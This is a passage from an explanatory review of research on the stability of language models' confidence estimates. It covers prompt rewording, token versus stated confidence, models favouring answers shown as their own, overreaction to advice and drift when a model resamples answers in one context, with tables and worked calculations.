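| Token confidence | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.28 |
| Platt scaling | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| P(True) | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.28 | 0.70 | 0.27 |
| Calib1 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.06 | 0.60 | 0.07 |
| SAPLMA | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.23 | 0.67 | 0.25 |
| P(IK) | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.64 | 0.10 |

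Among real methods, P(IK) is the counterpart of the constant estimator. It is computed without the answer, so its stability is perfect and its sensitivity is zero. SAPLMA has the opposite weakness. It depends on the final token, so small changes at the end of an answer can change its score a lot. On the lens question, it gave 0.07 to "Concave lens" and 1.00 to "Concave".

Comparing token confidence with Platt scaling shows a flaw in P-RB. Platt scaling adds no information to the token confidence and leaves its AUROC unchanged, but it squeezes the values into a narrower range. On the titanium question, token confidence ran from 0.79 to 1.00 across the ten prompts, while the Platt-scaled values ran from 0.68 to 0.73. The scaled values look more robust, but the difference in confidence between good and bad answers has shrunk too. A method's P-RB therefore means little without some measure of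 how much its confidence varies from answer to answer.

Across all methods, models and question sets, stability and sensitivity were strongly negatively correlated, with a Kendall's tau of −0.80 (on a scale from −1 to 1). P-RB correlated at −0.33 with AUROC, so the more robust methods tended to be worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. A model's accuracy was essentially unrelated to the robustness of its confidence.

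A good confidence method should be more sensitive to a change of answer when only one of the two answers is right than when both are right or both wrong. The sensitivity of P(True) averaged 0.231 when the two groups of answers were both right or both wrong, and 0.347 when only one group was right. For stated confidence, the averages were nearly the same, at 0.084 and 0.089.

Larger models within a family generally gave more robust and more stable stated confidence, but its sensitivity followed no consistent pattern, and the other methods showed no clear trend with size. Models trained to reason before answering scored about the same as the rest. Xia and colleagues suggest this may be because short factual questions need little reasoning. Most of the models they tested are from 2024, and the newest are small ones from December 2025, so these results are weak evidence about the frontier models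 of 2026.

### Rewording the request for confidence

Stated confidence did well on P-RB partly because the ten prompts varied the instruction to answer the question but not the request for confidence that followed. If the answer didn't change, the text just before the confidence number was almost the same across prompts.

In a second test, Xia and colleagues kept the instruction to answer fixed and varied the request for confidence in seven ways. They changed the scale (0 to 1, 0% to 100%, 0 to 10), changed the key word ("probability", "certainty", "confidence"), and asked for confidence as one of 13 phrases, either directly or as a multiple-choice option. P-RB fell from 0.986 to 0.913, so the average standard deviation rose about sixfold, from 0.014 to 0.087.

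Some of that rise comes from converting phrases into numbers. The highest phrase, "Almost certain", counts as 0.95, so a model that writes 1.00 on a numerical scale and then picks "Almost certain" appears to drop by 0.05, even though it gave the highest available confidence both times. Confidence on the numerical scales correlated better with key words than with phrases. Models of up to 32 billion parameters had the most trouble, especially with the multiple-choice phrases. Ghosh and colleagues likewise found that confidence expressed in three different formats barely correlated in small models.

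In September 2026, Meyer and colleagues tested two newer models, DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5. They first asked each model for the probability that its own answer was correct. They then repeated the question and answer with two other requests, one for the probability of correctness from 0 to 100 and one for the probability that the answer was wrong, which they subtracted from one. The requests had the same meaning and all asked for numbers, so the researchers didn't have to convert phrases into numbers.

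| Model and new request | Mean absolute change | Changed by at least 0.2 | Crossed 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Flash, 0 to 100 | 0.084 | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| DeepSeek Flash, probability of error | 0.043 | 4.0% | 4.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, 0 to 100 | 0.053 | 6.1% | 4.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, probability of error | 0.066 | 7.1% | 6.1% |

The reversed request changed DeepSeek Flash's confidence only half as much as the paraphrase did, even though it requires the model to turn its judgment around. The paraphrase also raised DeepSeek Flash's AUROC from 0.920 to 0.944, while the two new requests lowered Claude Sonnet 5's from 0.959 to 0.927 and 0.909.

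The study had only 99 answers per model, so 4.0% is four answers and 9.1% is nine. The true rates could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 10% and from 5% to 16%, respectively. The study also didn't include a repeat test with the original request. DeepSeek Flash ran at temperature zero, which removes most of the random variation, but Claude Sonnet 5 ran at its provider's default setting, so some of its changes would probably have happened without any rewording. For comparison, GPT-6.1 Sol's reports differed by an average of 2.3 percentage points when Jhang repeated the same request.

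*I-CALM* (2026) paraphrased the prompt for GPT-4o mini in four ways and also varied the format of the confidence report. Measures such as the Brier score hardly changed, but they are averages over a whole set of questions, so they can hide changes in individual answers.

### Crossing a threshold

If a system shows answers with a confidence of at least 0.8 and sends the rest to a person for checking, a fall from 0.99 to 0.85 has no effect, while a fall from 0.81 to 0.79 changes what the user sees. The number of decisions that change therefore depends on how many answers lie near the threshold as well as on the average change in confidence.

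Let $f(t)$ be the density of confidence values around the threshold $t$, so that a narrow band of width $w$ contains a share $f(t) \times w$ of the answers. Let $\Delta$ be the change in an answer's confidence when the prompt changes. An answer that starts a distance $u$ above the threshold crosses it if its confidence falls by more than $u$, and one that starts $u$ below crosses if its confidence rises by at least $u$. If the changes are similar for all answers in the region, adding up the crossings over all distances gives

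$$\text{share crossing} \approx f(t) \times E|\Delta|.$$

If confidence were spread evenly from 0 to 1, the density would be 1 everywhere, and the share of answers crossing a threshold would equal the mean absolute change in confidence. In Meyer and colleagues' four comparisons, the share crossing was between about 0.75 and 1.1 times the mean change, so the mean change is a fair first estimate. The share can be much larger when many confidences are close to the threshold. For example, if 30% of answers have confidences between 0.75 and 0.85, the density there is 3, and a mean change of 0.05 would move about 15% of all answers across a threshold of 0.8.

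Suppose a system handles 10,000 questions a day. At the rates that Meyer and colleagues found, rewording the request for confidence would change the decision on 400 to 900 of them. If about as many answers rise above the threshold as fall below it, the number shown each day will stay almost the same, and a developer who monitors only that number won't notice the change. But users will get some answers that the system would previously have held back, and people will spend time checking others that it would previously have shown. The study had only eight or nine wrong answers per model, too few to estimate how many of the crossings let an error through.

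The prompt also matters in systems that have no explicit threshold and let the model decide whether to answer. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) let GPT-4o decline to answer questions from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The model declined 72.2% of the time with a prompt that urged caution and 34.6% of the time with a neutral prompt.

These prompts differ in meaning, though, so the difference isn't a clean case of instability. A request for caution gives a model reason to require more confidence before answering, even if its confidence stays the same. Under both prompts, and in all eight combinations tested, models declined more often when their answer was wrong than when it was right. The wording of a prompt can also vary in attitude, as in one test in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026).

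### The same tokens in three contexts

Rewording the prompt can change token confidence far more than stated confidence. Kim and Kang asked five open models to give a best guess and the probability that it was correct, in one reply. They kept the guess, the stated probability and the correctness label fixed, then calculated the guess's token confidence in three scoring contexts. A scoring context is the text that comes before the answer when the experimenter looks up its token probabilities.

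| Context | User's part of the prompt | Assistant's part before the answer | Mean token confidence | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare question | Question, then "Answer:" | Nothing | 0.149 | 0.568 | 0.309 |
| Answer slot | Question only | "Answer:" | 0.185 | 0.549 | 0.297 |
| Guess slot | Request for a guess and its probability | "Guess:" | 0.732 | 0.757 | 0.308 |

Each model produced its answers in the guess slot. The figures are averages over 20 settings (five models with four sets of questions each).

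Researchers often want to know whether stated or token confidence is better. Kim and Kang call the difference between the two signals' scores on a metric the gap, and the change in that gap between the bare question and the guess slot the context shift. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.702, which was on average 0.134 higher than token confidence after a bare question but 0.055 lower than token confidence in the guess slot. The average context shift was 0.189, larger than the average absolute gap of 0.145 after a bare question, so the choice of context mattered more than the difference between the signals.

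For ECE, the average shift was 0.287 and the average gap 0.304. The table shows almost the same ECE in all three contexts because large movements in opposite directions largely cancel out in its averages. ECE can never be smaller than the difference between mean confidence and accuracy. If a model is right 80% of the time, its ECE is at least 0.65 when its mean token confidence is 0.15, but could be as low as 0.07 when the mean is 0.73. For a model that is right 30% of the time, the same increase in confidence raises the minimum ECE from 0.15 to 0.43. Token confidence was better calibrated in the guess slot in eight out of ten cases where accuracy was above one half, and in none where it was below.

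The signal that looked better changed in eight of the 20 settings under each metric, counting only statistically significant changes. The shift was at least as large in four bigger models, with up to 72 billion parameters.

A token confidence threshold chosen in one context therefore can't be reused in another. Mean token confidence after a bare question was 0.149, so at most 30% of those answers can have a token confidence of 0.5 or more, and a cutoff of 0.5 that worked in the guess slot would reject most of them. Recalibration doesn't solve this if the correction is fitted in one context and used in another. When Kim and Kang fitted a correction in the guess slot and applied it after a bare question, the Brier score was 0.124 worse than with a correction fitted after the bare question.

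A prompt ablation tested which part of the prompt causes the shift by pairing each of four versions of the user's part with each of the two markers that can stand before the answer. The table gives mean token confidence, with AUROC in brackets.

| User's part | "Answer:" | "Guess:" |
|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 0.185 (0.549) | 0.229 (0.611) |
| Instruction to give only a short guess | 0.562 (0.722) | 0.582 (0.719) |
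| Full request without the probability | 0.608 (0.742) | 0.663 (0.759) |
| Full request | 0.612 (0.709) | 0.732 (0.757) |

Most of the change comes with the instruction to give only a short guess, which doesn't mention confidence. With "Guess:" before the answer, also asking for a probability raises mean token confidence from 0.663 to 0.732 but leaves AUROC unchanged. With "Answer:", the same addition barely changes the mean and lowers AUROC from 0.742 to 0.709. The effect of an edit depends on the rest of the prompt, so no part accounts for a fixed share of the shift.

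### Is it still the same quantity?

There is a good reply to all this. Because a token probability depends partly on how the model is likely to word its reply, it should change with the prompt, and the model needn't have made any error. For an answer of one token, the probability splits into two factors:

$$P(\text{“Titanium”}) = P(\text{the reply will be titanium}) \times P(\text{it starts with “Titanium”} \mid \text{the reply will be titanium}).$$

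Only the first factor resembles confidence in titanium. Suppose it is 0.9 under every prompt. After a bare question, the model might start with "Titanium" in only 20% of the replies that give this answer, so the token probability is 0.18. After an instruction to give only the answer, the model might start with "Titanium" in 95% of those replies, which raises the token probability to 0.86 even though its confidence in titanium hasn't changed.

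Kim and Kang accept much of this. They note that a token score need not be a probability of correctness, and that no context is neutral. They also point out that AUROC depends only on how the answers rank, so a change of scale can't explain its rise from 0.568 to 0.757. But the second factor can differ between answers, which can change their order. Suppose a wrong answer to another question has a first factor of 0.5, and the model starts with the bare word 60% of the time after a bare question. Its token probability is then 0.30, above the 0.18 for titanium. If both second factors are 0.95, the wrong answer gets 0.48 and titanium gets 0.86, so the order reverses. The change in AUROC therefore shows that the score ranks answers differently, but not that the model's view of any of them has changed.

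The experiments partly support the reply. When Kim and Kang offered the models lettered options and the baseline prompt already asked for only a letter, the wording of the answers could vary very little. The average shift in ECE was 0.071, or 0.027 without Qwen3.5-9B, for which it stayed large, and the signal that was better under AUROC never changed. The shift was also weaker, with no consistent direction under AUROC, in versions of the five models that had not been trained to follow instructions. Those models often ignored the requested format, so an instruction to be brief would presumably do less to reduce variation in their wording.

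Wording is only part of the explanation. Each answer also has an advantage in the prompt that produced it, because the software chose the most probable tokens there. Kim and Kang compared each guess with the answer that the same model gave when they asked only for a short guess. After a bare question, the two had almost the same average token confidence. In the guess slot, the guess produced there scored 0.187 higher. If small changes in a prompt favor one candidate answer over another, the chosen answer's score will include that increase, and part of the increase will disappear in a different context.

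So a change in token confidence between contexts is not, by itself, evidence of unstable confidence. It leads to errors in practice when someone reads token confidence as a probability of correctness, or keeps the same threshold after changing the prompt. Kim and Kang recommend that a system that scores its own answers should calculate token confidence in the prompt that produced them. When they scored the short-guess answers, AUROC was highest in the prompt that had produced them, at 0.775, compared with 0.730 in the guess slot.

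### Supplying the answer

The same defense doesn't apply to stated confidence, because the prompt asks directly for the probability that an answer is correct. Kim and Kang tested stated confidence with what they call a supplied-answer probe. They wrote an answer of their choice after "Guess:" and let the model add only the probability. As a check, they first supplied the model's own answer. On average, 96.9% of the stated confidences stayed exactly the same, so the procedure itself has little effect on them.

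They then supplied two correct forms of the same answer, like "Muhammad Ali" and "Cassius Clay". TriviaQA lists several accepted forms for each answer and marks one as the main one. When the main form differed from the first alternative on the list, the models gave it 0.152 more confidence. When the two were identical, the difference was −0.002. The effect varied widely between models, averaging 0.030 for Llama-3-8B and 0.225 for Qwen3.5-9B over all the TriviaQA questions. The main form was also closer to the models' own wording, matching their correct answers in 77% of cases, compared with 18% for the alternative.

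This dependence on form matters more because the models gave the correct answer only 0.056 more confidence on average than a plausible wrong answer, which was one that another model had given to the same question. In 46% of pairs the two received the same confidence, and in 22% the wrong answer received more. On TriviaQA, replacing the main form of the correct answer with the first alternative put the wrong answers ahead by 0.019. The models could still recognize an absurd answer, giving an average confidence of only 0.183 to the correct answer to an unrelated question.

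On questions a model had answered incorrectly, its confidence in its own wrong answer was 0.044 higher than in another model's wrong answer, and about the same as in the correct answer. The prompt did not include the answer's source, so the preference may come from the same knowledge that led the model to choose that answer, rather than from recognizing the answer as its own.

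## Showing a model its own earlier answer

Kim and Kang's models favored their own wrong answers only slightly. Confidence shifts much further when the conversation shows that the model gave the answer itself. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues at Google DeepMind and University College London isolated this shift by asking a model each question twice and either showing or hiding its first answer the second time. The numbers below come from their July 2025 preprint, *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*. A journal version, *Competing biases underlie overconfidence and underconfidence in LLMs*, appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026.

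### Two turns

In the first turn, the model chooses between two possible latitudes for a city, such as 16.8 and 25.3 for Ban Pa Sak. The researchers made each wrong option by raising or lowering the true latitude by 50%. With that gap, their main model, Gemma 3 12B, was right about three-quarters of the time. They read its confidence from the probabilities of the tokens "a" and "b" after the words "My answer is:". These probabilities were too extreme, so they divided the token scores by 3.3, the value that minimized expected calibration error (ECE) on 40,000 separate questions. This correction changes a raw probability of 0.99 to 0.80.

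In the second turn, the model receives the question again with its first reply, either intact or with "xx" in place of the letter. A new message then introduces another language model, described as trained on the same data, and asks for a final answer. The message gives this adviser's accuracy, from 50% (chance) to 100% in steps of 10, and its answer, which may agree with the model's first choice, oppose it or also be blanked out. The adviser is fictional, and the researchers write the advice each condition requires. The two displays, three types of advice and six accuracies make 36 conditions, and Gemma 3 12B answered 2,000 questions in each.

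Researchers couldn't run this experiment on people, because people remember the answer they just chose and can't judge the question again as if they hadn't. In one study that Kumaran and colleagues cite, people first judged which way a field of dots was moving and then estimated the exact direction, and their estimates leaned toward their earlier judgment. A language model has access to an earlier turn only through the context, so researchers can erase its choice by replacing one letter. They can still measure how confident the model was in that choice, because reading confidence from the token probabilities adds nothing to the context.

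They track confidence in the option the model chose first, even if it later switches. If a model choosing between a and b starts with 0.8 on b and ends with 0.7 on a, its confidence in b has fallen from 0.8 to 0.3.

### When there is no advice

If the adviser's answer is blank, nothing in the second turn bears on the latitude, and the ideal final confidence is the initial one. Kumaran and colleagues sort the trials into groups by ideal confidence and average the signed difference between observed and ideal confidence. With $n_m$ of $N$ trials in group $m$, the score is

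$$\sum_m \frac{n_m}{N}\left(\text{observed}_m - \text{ideal}_m\right).$$

A positive score means that the model ended up more confident in its first choice than it should have been.

| Model, no advice | First answer hidden | First answer shown | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.001 | 0.210 | 0.209 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −0.079 | 0.144 | 0.223 |
| GPT-4o | −0.154 | 0.136 | 0.290 |

Psychologists call the human counterpart of this rise choice-supportive bias, the tendency to judge an option more favorably after choosing it.

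Even in the hidden condition, where GPT-4o received no information, its confidence in its first choice fell by 0.154 on average. Like Kim and Kang's guesses, the first choice may lose part of its advantage outside the prompt that produced it. The statement that "xx" has replaced the original answer might also suggest that something was wrong with that answer. The difference between the two conditions is therefore a better measure of the effect of showing the answer than the score from the shown condition alone. But the statement about "xx" appears only in the hidden condition, so it could account for some of the difference.

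Because the score is signed, rises and falls cancel out. Gemma 3 12B's 0.001 means that its confidence didn't drift on average, not that it stayed the same on each question. The model's changes of answer show how much its confidence moved on individual questions. Over all types of advice, it changed its answer in 32.5% of trials with the first answer hidden and 13.1% with it shown. With the answer hidden, it switched in 85.0% of trials after opposing advice and almost never after supporting advice, so it must have switched in about 12% of trials with no advice to average 32.5%. With the answer shown, it switched in 39.2% of trials after opposing advice and never otherwise.

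Without any advice, showing the model its first answer cut how often Gemma 3 12B changed its answer from about 12% to zero, and how often GPT-4o did from 35.2% to 0.7%. Showing the answer reduced random variation but also introduced a systematic shift. A developer who looked only at how often the model kept its answer would have concluded that its confidence had become more reliable.

### Copying

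A model that just repeats the letter it sees would also rarely change its answer. To test whether the model was doing this, Kumaran and colleagues gave it a task it could do perfectly, identifying the even number in a pair of two-digit numbers. When they replaced its correct first answer with the wrong one, the model changed the displayed answer in 74.5% of trials, compared with 8.8% when they displayed its real answer. So it must have processed the numbers again rather than only copying the letter.

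This rules out blind copying, but not a weaker influence from the earlier answer. A model that is 60% confident about a latitude might still favor the letter it is shown, and an easy task can't reveal that because copying is least likely when the right answer is obvious. The 25.5% of trials in which the model kept the wrong answer don't isolate copying either, because some of them included advice.

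Showing a model its first answer makes it less likely to change that answer, even when the prompt also contains the facts needed to answer. Kumaran and colleagues invented cities with random four-letter names and put 400 of them in the prompt with their latitudes. Accuracy was 76.0%, about the same as for real cities. The model changed its answer in 33.2% of trials when the first answer was hidden and 17.2% when it was shown. This difference of 16.0 percentage points is most of the 19.4-point difference found for real cities. It should have been much smaller if the effect arose simply because text in the context outweighs knowledge stored in the weights.

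### What advice should do

The conditions with advice do contain evidence, so confidence should change, and Bayes' theorem gives the amount. Suppose a model is 80% confident in b, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time answers a. The adviser gives that answer 30% of the time if b is correct and 70% of the time if a is correct, so

$$P(b \mid \text{adviser answers } a) = \frac{0.8 \times 0.3}{0.8 \times 0.3 + 0.2 \times 0.7} = \frac{0.24}{0.38} \approx 0.63.$$

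Confidence in b should fall by 0.17, and the model should keep its answer. If the adviser had also answered b, the same calculation would give a confidence of 0.56/0.62, or about 0.90.

When its first answer was hidden, Gemma 3 12B changed its confidence by 2.58 times the ideal amount after opposing advice and by 1.095 times after supporting advice. If those ratios applied exactly to this example, opposing advice would lower the model's confidence from 0.80 to 0.37 and reverse its answer, while supporting advice would raise its confidence to 0.91. The ratios were 3.40 and 1.26 for Gemma 3 27B, and 2.44 and 1.08 for GPT-4o.

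Part of the asymmetry arises because confidence can't rise above 1, which leaves less room to overreact to supporting advice. Suppose a model overreacted equally in both directions by counting the 70% adviser's answer twice, as if two independent advisers had given it. Its confidence would move to 0.42 after opposing advice and 0.96 after supporting advice, which are changes of 2.2 and 1.5 times the ideal. The observed ratios are further apart, so the models do seem to give opposing advice more weight.

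Ratios also become very large when the ideal change is small, and for an adviser at chance the ideal change is zero. Measuring the confidence at which the model switches answers avoids this problem. On a two-option question, an ideal reasoner given opposing advice should switch only if the adviser's accuracy is higher than the reasoner's own confidence. The table gives the initial confidence below which Gemma 3 12B switched more than half the time when its answer was hidden.

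| Adviser's stated accuracy | Ideal switching point | Observed switching point |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.96 |

An adviser with 50% accuracy on a two-option question provides no evidence, and the prompt told the model that 50% was random chance. Yet Gemma 3 12B usually switched from its first choice to this adviser's answer unless its initial confidence was at least 0.77. This is confidence instability in the strict sense, even though the condition was labeled as advice. The model couldn't see its own first answer in these trials, so it was following the only answer shown rather than yielding to criticism of something it had said.

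The ideal calculation assumes that the adviser's mistakes are independent of the model's, although according to the prompt both had the same training data. Suppose both are wrong on 15% of the questions in the example, rather than the 6% that independence implies. Confidence should then be 0.75 after disagreement and 0.81 after agreement. The model's overreaction to opposing advice would look worse, and its response to supporting advice would no longer look sensible. If the adviser were more accurate than the model, shared mistakes would instead justify a larger drop in confidence after disagreement.

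### Two errors that can cancel

When the first answer is visible and the advice opposes it, seeing the answer raises the model's confidence in it, and the advice lowers that confidence too much.

| Advice and display | Gemma 3 12B | Gemma 3 27B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supporting, hidden | 0.051 | 0.027 | −0.015 |
| Supporting, shown | 0.090 | 0.069 | 0.047 |
| Opposing, hidden | −0.300 | −0.338 | −0.312 |
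| Opposing, shown | 0.086 | 0.007 | −0.250 |

Gemma 3 27B's 0.007 looks almost perfect only because two large errors nearly cancel. In GPT-4o they don't cancel, because the effect of the advice is stronger. After opposing advice, GPT-4o switched in 87.9% of trials when its first answer was hidden and 83.8% when it was shown. A test that always shows the first answer would therefore make Gemma 3 27B look rational and GPT-4o look easily swayed, even though both have much the same two faults.

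DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter chat model was an exception to this pattern. When Kumaran and colleagues tested it on an arithmetic task, it changed its answer more often after supporting advice (47.2%) than after opposing advice (33.7%). They concluded that the model couldn't follow the advice, and they didn't analyze it further.

### Could a choice be evidence?

The best defense of the models is that an earlier answer may itself be evidence. People who have forgotten why they chose an option can reasonably assume they had a reason, and some theories of human confidence say people routinely do this. A model shown that it answered b might likewise infer that some of its information favors b.

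The size of the effect counts against this for Gemma 3 12B. It was right on about 76% of questions, so suppose its average confidence was also 0.76. If a second, fully independent source with the same accuracy then gave the same answer, confidence should rise to

$$\frac{0.76^2}{0.76^2 + 0.24^2} \approx 0.91.$$

That is a rise of 0.15, while showing the model its earlier answer produced a rise of 0.21. The earlier answer deserves far less weight because it isn't independent, and the model's initial confidence already reflects whatever favored it.

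With its earlier answer hidden, Gemma 3 12B's average confidence returned to within 0.001 of its starting value. Showing the answer could help if the model had lost something between turns, but there was no average loss of confidence to repair. The model also hadn't written any reasoning before answering that could have been lost.

Keeping a visible earlier answer is easier to defend for o1-preview, a 2024 OpenAI model that reasons at length before it answers, because the answer can stand in for that reasoning. Kumaran and colleagues found that showing the answer reduced the model's changes of mind from 42.6% to 18.1% across all types of advice, and some of that reduction could be sensible. They couldn't measure the model's confidence because OpenAI doesn't release its token probabilities.

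Kumaran and colleagues also ran trials in which they told Gemma that the first answer came from another language model of similar size. Showing the answer then no longer had an effect. Gemma changed its mind in 31.3% of trials when the answer was hidden and 33.2% when it was shown. If Gemma were using the answer as evidence about latitudes, an answer from a comparable model should have counted at least as much as its own, because another model may know different things. They conclude that the bias comes from a drive for self-consistency. However, they also told Gemma that the other model's accuracy was unknown, which is a reason to discount its answer. Stating an accuracy of 76% would have made the comparison fairer.

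Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues provide a test without that weakness, since they changed only whether an answer appeared in the assistant's part of the conversation or the user's. They used MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions, and presented each option once in each part. An answer was therefore no more likely to be correct in one part than in the other. The models could not infer this, however, and in ordinary use an answer in the assistant's part usually is the model's own choice, so some extra trust in it might be defensible.

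But Qwen3-30B must also have become more confident in options it would have rejected, simply because they appeared as its own answers. Only one option in four can be a model's first choice, so raising confidence in that option alone, even from 0 to 1, would raise the average over all four by at most 0.25. Qwen3-30B's average rose by 0.354 when it stated a percentage and by 0.461 when it chose a phrase. The effect varied a great deal between models, and the corresponding rises for Llama 3.1 70B were only 0.015 and 0.025.

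### Evidence from newer studies

Nobody seems to have repeated the comparison of shown and hidden answers on 2026 frontier models. Several studies that year test parts of the explanation, mostly on smaller or older models.

If self-consistency is the cause, labeling text as the model's own should change how much weight the model gives it, whichever side the text supports. *Who Flips?* (2026) tested this by giving seven models arguments against their answers, either anonymously or with a note saying the model had written them in an earlier session. The note made every model change its answer more often, by 7.1 percentage points on average, which stubbornness can't explain. The models appear to give extra weight to text labeled as their own.

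Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, looked for the mechanism inside 22 open-weight models with up to 73 billion parameters. He placed "Yes" or "No" in the model's own turn as the answer to a question such as "Is chess a sport?", so the two versions of each conversation differed by a single token. He then asked a different question about the same topic and measured how far the planted answer shifted the odds of "Yes". Within each model, the shift depended largely on one pattern of internal activity shared by all the topics tested. Removing this pattern left at most 17% of the shift, while removing a random pattern left most of it.

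This is related evidence rather than a replication, because the second question is about a different claim. It also doesn't prove that the model is irrational. The main version of the experiment asks the model to answer as a randomly selected adult in an opinion survey, so the first answer provides information about which adult the model is supposed to be. Someone who thinks chess is a sport may well be more likely to call it physically demanding. This objection applies less to another version Armstrong ran, which used an ordinary assistant prompt.

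### What the extra confidence does

Extra confidence matters more if the model acts on it. Kumaran and others at Google DeepMind tested whether models do this in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (March 2026), since published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. GPT-4o first answered 1,000 factual questions with four options each, then answered them again with a fifth option, to abstain. It abstained on 56.6% of the questions. When its initial token confidence was 0.1 higher, its chance of abstaining was about 12 percentage points lower.

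To test whether confidence causes the decision or only correlates with it, the researchers changed Gemma 3 27B's internal activity directly. They took the average difference in activity between high-confidence and low-confidence trials and added or subtracted it while the model worked on new questions. The model abstained on 66.5% of questions with the strongest push toward low confidence and 7.0% with the strongest push toward high confidence. Accuracy on the questions it answered fell slightly, from 59.2% to 53.7%, so the extra confidence mostly made the model answer more questions.

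The researchers defined high-confidence trials by how far the best answer beat the option to abstain, so the push was partly away from abstaining by definition, which makes the experiment a little circular. Still, it makes the effect of showing a model its own answer look more serious. Seeing its own answer raised GPT-4o's confidence by 0.14 on average across all types of advice. If that rise affected abstention as other differences in confidence do, it would reduce abstention by about 17 points, although neither study tested this.

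Stated confidence may track a model's commitment to its answer more closely than it tracks whether the answer is right. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* compared how well confidence predicts each of the two, measuring commitment by whether the model later stands by its answer. In four models without written reasoning, including Gemma 4 31B, the AUROC was higher for commitment than for correctness, by a median of 0.13 when the model stated its confidence as a phrase and 0.20 when it gave a number. For token confidence, the median difference was 0.02. The pattern for stated confidence also held in four reasoning models, including a preview of Gemini 3 Flash. If stated confidence partly measures commitment, showing a model its earlier answer could raise its stated confidence without changing its estimate of whether the answer is right.

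As a simple remedy, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest presenting the model's answer as the user's before asking for confidence. Compared with leaving the answer in the assistant's turn, this lowered ECE by an average of 0.098 for P(True), 0.179 for percentages and 0.261 for phrases. Some of that gain may have little to do with whose answer it appears to be, because the models were already overconfident and almost anything that lowered their confidence would have improved their calibration. The same change could worsen the calibration of an underconfident model.

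## Answering the same question many times in one context

Showing a model one of its earlier answers usually raises its confidence in that answer. To study what happens when earlier answers accumulate, Kim and colleagues had a model write a long list of answers to one multiple-choice question, with all its previous answers visible each time. They call this prompted predictive resampling. Because every answer is one letter, they could read the exact probability of each option from the token scores at every step.

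Their prompt for Llama-3.1-8B, the main model, asks for 100 letters, one per line. It tells the model to decide how likely each option is to be correct, then draw each letter at random from those probabilities, ignoring the letters before it. A model that did exactly this would have the same probabilities on line 100 as on line 1.

### Why the average should not move

A model that does take its earlier letters into account can still be coherent, as long as its probabilities don't move in a predictable direction. Suppose a question has options a, b and c, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for the first answer. If that answer is a, the probability of a on the next line rises to 0.64. If it is b or c, the probability of a falls to 0.54. Over many runs, the average probability of a on the second line is

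$$0.6 \times 0.64 + 0.4 \times 0.54 = 0.60.$$

The probability changes in every run, but its average across runs stays the same, as the martingale property requires. The model sampled the first answer from its own probabilities, so that answer provides no new information about the question.

To measure violations, Kim and colleagues compare the distribution of the next answer with the distribution of an answer further down the list. Let $p_n^{(k)}$ be the distribution of the answer $k$ lines ahead, given the first $n$ answers. The expected martingale drift is

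$$\overline{\text{EMD}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k} E\left[d\left(p_n^{(k)}, p_n^{(1)}\right)\right],$$

where $K$ is the number of values of $k$, $d$ adds up the absolute differences over the options, and the expectation covers different questions and different lists so far. (EMD more often stands for earth mover's distance, which is a different measure.)

Here is the calculation for $k = 2$ with an empty list and a less coherent model:

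| First answer | Its probability | Next is a | Next is b | Next is c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| b | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| c | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Weighted average | | 0.65 | 0.24 | 0.11 |

The distribution one step ahead is (0.60, 0.30, 0.10) and the distribution two steps ahead is (0.65, 0.24, 0.11), so the drift is 0.05 + 0.06 + 0.01 = 0.12. Half of that, 0.06, is the share of the probability that moved from one option to another. For larger $k$ there are too many possible lists to add up, so Kim and colleagues average over simulated ones. The simulation adds some noise, and because the distance can't be negative, even a perfectly coherent model would usually score slightly above zero.

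### Early drift and late drift

On a question from CommonsenseQA, a set of five-option questions about everyday knowledge, Llama-3.1-8B's average distribution shifted markedly over roughly the first five answers and then leveled off. Kim and colleagues call this unstable phase a burn-in, a term from statistical simulation, where researchers discard the early part of a run because it still depends on the starting point. OLMo-3-7B, a newer open model, also drifted most at the start of its lists.

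Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, found that models' predictions can drift late in a list. They showed models 20 to 100 coin tosses, described as independent tosses of one coin with an unknown bias, and had the models continue the list. When the continuation was half as long as the original list, the average outcome stayed steady for most models. When it was twice as long, the average drifted for more of them. At ten times the length, which they tried only on Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, the average kept drifting toward the outcome labeled 1. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed on an invented medical task, in which they predicted whether patients with or without a fever had a new disease. Falck and colleagues call such changes "introspective hallucinations", because the model's prediction changes after it has seen nothing new except its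 own output.

These results are compatible. Falck and colleagues gave their models at least 20 real tosses in the context, so the models never started from an empty list. The late drift may come from occasional slips that add up. If a model has a 1% chance of slipping at each step, the chance of at least one slip is 22% over 25 steps and 63% over 100.

The martingale property requires a steady average from every point in the list, so a steady average from the start is necessary but not sufficient. For example, if a model picks a or b with equal probability on the first line and then always switches to the other letter, its average probability of a is 0.5 on every line. But after an a, the probability of another a is 0 on the next line and 1 on the line after that, so anyone who can see the list can predict how the probabilities will move. Kim and colleagues' drift score can detect this pattern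 because it also starts from lists that already contain two, four, six or eight answers. From any of those points, the model's drift two steps ahead is 2, the highest possible value.

A language model's answers can be accurate on average and still depend strongly on each other. *Structured Inference with Large Language Gibbs* (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B generate random numbers. Numbers written in a single list matched the requested distribution better than numbers from separate requests, but each number in the list depended heavily on the ones before it.

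### Seeds and fine-tuning

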